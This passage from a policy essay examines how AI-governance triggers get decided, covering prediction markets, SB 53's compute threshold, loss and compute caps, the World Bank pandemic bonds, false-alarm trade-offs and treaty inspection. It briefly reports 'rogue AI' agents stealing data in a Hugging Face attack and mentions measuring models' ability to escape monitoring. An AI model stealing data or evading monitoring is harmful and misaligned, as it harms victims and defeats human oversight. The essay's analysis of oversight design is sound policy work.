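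Outsiders are much more useful when the data are public. ErnestScribbler checked METR's analysis without a bond or a token, and published the code. A developer that wanted more such checks could release harmless test results and pay a fixed reward for any error that changes a score by a stated amount. Anyone could confirm the error by running the corrected code, so no crowd vote would be needed.

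### A forecast market as an early warning

A prediction market like Polymarket also produces forecasts. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 30 cents, traders put the chance of that event at about 30 percent. Traders could bet on whether an independent panel will find that any model has crossed a given threshold within the next six months.

The main benefit would be time to prepare, since laboratory trials take months and few experts can run them. If the price rose from 5 cents to 25, the panel could recruit specialists, reserve a laboratory and write harder tests before the developer had a finished model. A 25 percent chance is far too low to support a finding that a model crossed the threshold, but it is a good reason to start preparing early. gentic.news similarly suggests that frameworks add intermediate warning levels, because a single final threshold encourages companies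 to conclude "not crossed".

Forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. Subject experts and skilled forecasters expected that, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 27 percent of the people with AI and 12 percent of those without it would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's January 2026 forecasts about software, which seemed much too low about a month later. These errors make forecasts a poor substitute for evidence, though a market's price could at least adjust as news arrived.

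If the contract paid out when a company announced that its model had crossed the threshold, the price would partly reflect how willing the company was to admit it. Basing the payout on the panel's ruling would avoid that problem, provided that panel members and their staff could not trade. The market question should name only the threshold, since a market on particular weapons or methods might draw attention to the most promising ones.

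The market price should trigger only preparation, not safeguards or a delay. If a price of 50 cents automatically stopped a release, a developer with a product worth $500 million could afford to spend heavily to keep the price at 49, and a competitor could spend to push it up. If the same price only made the panel start hiring, neither would gain much by manipulating it. Low limits on each trader's stake would also help, but they would weaken the incentive to do expensive research. The panel should ignore the price when it rules, because otherwise traders' bets would influence the verdict they were betting on.

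## Who should decide whether a policy's trigger has been met?

When a company decides that its model has crossed a threshold in its own framework, the extra safeguards apply only to that company. A government can attach much larger consequences to the same kind of condition. It can pause training across an industry, require a licence, release emergency money or bring a treaty duty into force, but somebody must first establish that the condition has been met.

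In AI, this kind of policy grew out of company promises. Holden Karnofsky, who now works on Anthropic's policy, described the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if it needs time to add them. His main example was a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer without strong protection against misuse and theft should not deploy or even store such a model. Companies could adopt these rules voluntarily, and regulators might later enforce them.

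People who expect the danger next year and people who think it may never come can both accept such a rule, because the second group expects it to require little more than some testing. But the two groups will probably interpret the evidence differently when it arrives, and a lot of money may then depend on the interpretation. Karnofsky also suggested a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests show a model getting close to the dangerous capability, which means somebody has to decide what counts as close.

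Several proposals from late 2026 would set limits on AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable, and having an independent auditor check the figures. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

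A law can establish its triggering fact in three basic ways:

| | Fixed number | Named official or panel | Market price or staked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have to establish | A measurement | Whether the evidence meets a described condition | Only the price or the count |
| Use of private evidence | Possible, if somebody inspects the records | Possible, with legal powers | Only through leaks or insiders' bets |
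| Response to something the drafters missed | None until somebody amends the law | Possible within the official's powers | Depends on how traders or voters read the question |
| Cheapest way to cheat | Stay just under the number, or misreport it | Lobby the official or withhold evidence | Trade heavily or buy votes |

### A precise number and a private fact

The best-known fixed threshold in AI law is for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results).

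The number has an advantage over a capability test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Checking it takes arithmetic and honest records. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the format developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips.

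But outsiders rarely see the records, so they estimate the total from prices, speeds and the number of chips a company is thought to own. On December 2, 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, ten times California's threshold. Two days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high.

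Careful estimates were wrong too. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, three times the legal threshold. If the true figure were a quarter of that estimate, a case Nesov also considered, it would be 7.5 × 10^25, and the models would fall below the threshold.

A token vote on December 2 about whether one of those models had exceeded 10^26 would probably have given the wrong answer. Voters would have had several published estimates above the line and no training logs. They would also have expected one another to rely on the same estimates, so "yes" could have won by a huge margin even if everyone voted honestly. An escalation game would have done no better unless someone from Anthropic took part, because nobody else had grounds to stake money on "no". An auditor with the logs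 could have added up the operations.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic despite Kaplan's correction. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 operations. One model above that threshold is enough to bring a developer under the act. But some duties apply separately to each model above the threshold, such as publishing a report when the model is released. A model below the threshold would be exempt from these duties even if it were more dangerous than older models above it.

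The gap will widen as training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 in just over two years.

A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also more small companies. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) described a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover start-ups. EconoTimes compared the proposed threshold with leading models a hundred times above it, but most of this year's Claude models are less than ten times above it. Sacks is still right that a company can use 10^25 operations on a model that is far from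 the frontier.

Pachocki's loss limits would follow capability more closely in one respect, because better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

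A loss limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might bring its own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so a common limit would first need a common test. Anthropic would rather combine evaluations of finished models, measures of their ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI, with independent evaluators involved. That combination might describe the danger better than any single number, but somebody would have to weigh the three, which would again require a panel.

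Even a rule about compute requires judgement if it limits what a company uses the compute for. Larsen and Dean suggest a 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year. An auditor would have to decide whether each experiment counted as capabilities research or safety research, and many experiments serve both. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic logging and auditing would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Auditors would then catch a company far over the cap, but might not be able to tell whether one close to it had complied.

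Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor figures such as how it allocates its computing power. Evaluators with that access could also confirm the total computing power used to train a model. For their finding to trigger a law, they would need a duty to report it to the state, and the company would have to lose the power to remove them.

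### What happened to the World Bank's pandemic bonds?

The World Bank's pandemic bonds were a real test of a detailed numerical trigger. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017. Together with related insurance contracts, they would pay up to $425 million to the world's poorest countries if a serious outbreak occurred. Investors earned interest of 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a standard bank rate, depending on the risk they took, and could lose some or all of their money in a pandemic. The extra interest came to about $25 million a year. In return, the money was supposed to arrive quickly, without donors having to meet and agree on an amount.

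Under the contract, a new coronavirus triggered a payout only if the outbreak was at least 12 weeks old, had killed a minimum number of people, and had caused at least 20 deaths in a second country. Cases also had to be still growing, according to a statistical formula. An outside modelling firm checked these conditions against published health data, so neither the bank nor the investors decided whether to pay.

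The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and called it a pandemic on March 11. The modelling firm confirmed only in mid-April that the outbreak had met every condition. By then more than 130,000 people had died worldwide. The bonds and insurance contracts paid the maximum for a coronavirus, about $196 million. The money went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

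Much of the delay was built into the contract. A 12-week wait protects investors from paying for an outbreak that soon fades, but cases that double every week grow about 4,000-fold in that time. The growth condition also relied on case counts from countries that could test few people, so a country that couldn't detect its cases might appear to have none.

Critics had seen the weakness a year earlier. An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds did not pay out for it because only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the design made payment too unlikely and too late. The bank let the bonds expire in July 2020 and did not replace them.

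The trigger worked in the narrow sense that investors lost money when the conditions were met, and nobody could stop the payment by lobbying. But the drafters had chosen facts that were easy to verify and acceptable to investors, and those facts came too late to be useful. A separate cash fund in the same scheme, whose managers could use their judgement, did pay for the Ebola response.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53 for a similar reason. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state found that the attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold. The act treats a loss of control as reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had stolen data without physically hurting anyone. As with Ebola, a clear rule missed roughly the kind of event it was written for. A policy should therefore also let a named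 body act on a serious event that the numbers don't cover.

### Who may change the number?

California's lawmakers have considered several answers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" without a new law, according to the Assembly. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature.

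The act requires the department to assess the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to a California Legislature analysis. Kaplan's correction came four weeks before the first deadline. A fixed review date is useful because an official has to look at the number even without a scandal. But the Legislature can ignore the department's advice. A stronger rule would put the department's recommendation into effect after, say, 60 days unless lawmakers voted against it.

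A newer California bill would change the numbers much more often. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would cap the share of computing that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to self-improving AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every three months. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced the bill, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

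Quarterly changes would suit a field in which the leading models last only a few months. But they would also give companies four chances a year to lobby the same office, and somebody would have to rank the labs by speed before the caps could apply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting can leave society exposed. Acting early is less risky for an office that can correct its mistakes quickly. The office should publish its reasons, and a new cap should never apply to a quarter that has already begun.

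### When a price pulls the trigger

A market price can move within minutes, so it avoids the pandemic bonds' delay, but it can be manipulated once a policy depends on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a panel later finds that a certain model crossed a threshold, and a law pauses the model's release once the contract's price reaches 25 cents. If the true chance is 30 percent, the developer can hold the price down by offering unlimited contracts at 24 cents, losing an average of 6 cents on each. If other traders spend $10 million, they buy about 41.7 million contracts, and the developer expects to lose $2.5 million. It also has to lock up nearly $32 million to guarantee the payouts. If the pause would cost the developer $500 million, it can expect to save money by holding the price down.

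Regulators could make this more expensive by using the average price over a month. If another $10 million arrived every day for 30 days, the expected loss would rise to $75 million, still far less than $500 million. Regulators could also ban the developer from trading, but it might trade through friends or suppliers whose trades would be hard to trace.

A contract on the danger itself can have no stable price if that price triggers a pause. Suppose the contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens within a year, the chance of disaster is 30 percent without a pause and 5 percent with one, and a price of 20 cents or more triggers the pause. If traders expect a pause, the contract is worth 5 cents, which is too low to trigger one. If they expect no pause, it is worth 30 cents, which is high enough to trigger one. Either expectation would therefore turn out to be wrong. Economists have found similar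 problems with proposals to convert a bank's debt into shares when its share price falls.

One answer is to run a market on what would happen without the pause, and refund every bet if the pause goes ahead. The price should then stay near 30 cents whatever traders expect the government to do. But the refunds would make it easy to create a false alarm. A group that wanted a pause could bid the price up to 40 cents and get all its money back once the pause began, so the manipulation, like the bribe described earlier, would cost nothing if it succeeded. The government could ignore the price in a random one in 20 cases, so that some bets still paid out, but it would struggle to justify skipping a necessary pause because of a lottery.

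A staked vote avoids these two problems, but the sums involved are too large for it to be secure. A three-month pause for companies that earn $10 billion a month would cost them $30 billion. Under Augur's security condition, the tokens would have to be worth at least $60 billion to make buying the vote unprofitable. That is about 7,000 times what all of Augur's tokens were worth in January 2026.

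### False alarms and delay

A trigger with severe consequences also has to be right about models that are safe. Imagine that officials test 40 models a year and only one has the dangerous capability. The test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5 percent of the time. On average it produces nearly two false alarms a year and 0.9 real ones, so about two alarms in three are false. A second body that tests every model independently can reduce either kind of error, but not both:

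| Rule | Chance of catching the dangerous model | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | About 2 |
| Both bodies must agree | 81% | About 0.1 |
| Either body is enough | 99% | About 3.8 |

A policy could use both two-body rules at different stages. A finding by either body would start a limited, temporary measure, and the full measure would begin only if both agreed. Each body would need to gather its own evidence, because if both relied on the same test results from the developer, they would tend to make the same mistakes, as the AI models did when they answered Kalshi's questions.

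The temporary measure should be easy to reverse. Officials could, for example, stop companies from starting larger training runs while existing products stayed on sale. If that cost the industry $20 million a week and the review took six weeks, each false alarm would cost $120 million. American federal courts generally require whoever wins a temporary injunction to put up security for the other side's losses in case the injunction proves wrongful. Most nonprofits could not put up $120 million, and the federal government is exempt. For AI, the state could instead pay part of the losses after a false alarm, though officials who feared the bill might then hesitate to act when a trigger had been met.

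Without a temporary measure, delay helps whoever opposes the policy, such as companies facing a pause or bondholders whose money would be paid out. If the law instead forbids a release until a panel finds the model safe, delay hurts the developer and helps opponents of the release. Lawmakers therefore decide whom delay hurts when they choose what must be proved.

They should also say what happens if nobody decides in time. In a dispute about one model, the developer can bear the risk of delay, as suggested earlier. But an industry-wide pause also stops companies that have none of the disputed records. If the company under examination is late with its evidence, the restriction on that company should continue. If everyone has cooperated and the panel is slow, the wider restrictions should lapse after a fixed period such as 60 days. Otherwise, people who wanted a permanent pause could get one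 by leaving panel seats empty.

### Who can bind rival states?

Nobody can force the United States or China to accept a ruling on whether an AI treaty's trigger has been met. International courts generally need a government's consent to hear a case against it. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but both countries can veto them.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a default that kept a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no single country could protect Iran by blocking a decision. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025, and by its terms the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused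 to recognise it. The default settled what would happen if the Council was deadlocked, but it couldn't make powerful governments carry out the result.

Under an AI treaty, it would also be hard to establish the facts. Many proposals rely on inspectors counting chips, because large computing sites are hard to hide. backslashN points out that Anthropic's figures are a problem for such plans. One of them, Plan A, would let everyone share better training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every computing site large enough to use them. If leading models take less compute than Plan A's designers thought, a secret project could be smaller and therefore easier to hide. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, for instance, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 3,200.

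Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and estimated that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods. That might leave inspectors some time, but the treaty's compute threshold would have to fall as methods improved. Each government would have to agree to every change or hand the decision to someone else.

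Rival states might accept a narrower arrangement in which a joint technical body inspects sites and reports the facts, and each government keeps the right to suspend its own obligations if the report shows a breach. The body would need inspectors from both sides and a deadline, and either side should be able to publish a dissent. The body could not stop a government from building a forbidden model, but it could warn the other government in time to respond if its inspectors had access to the right buildings.
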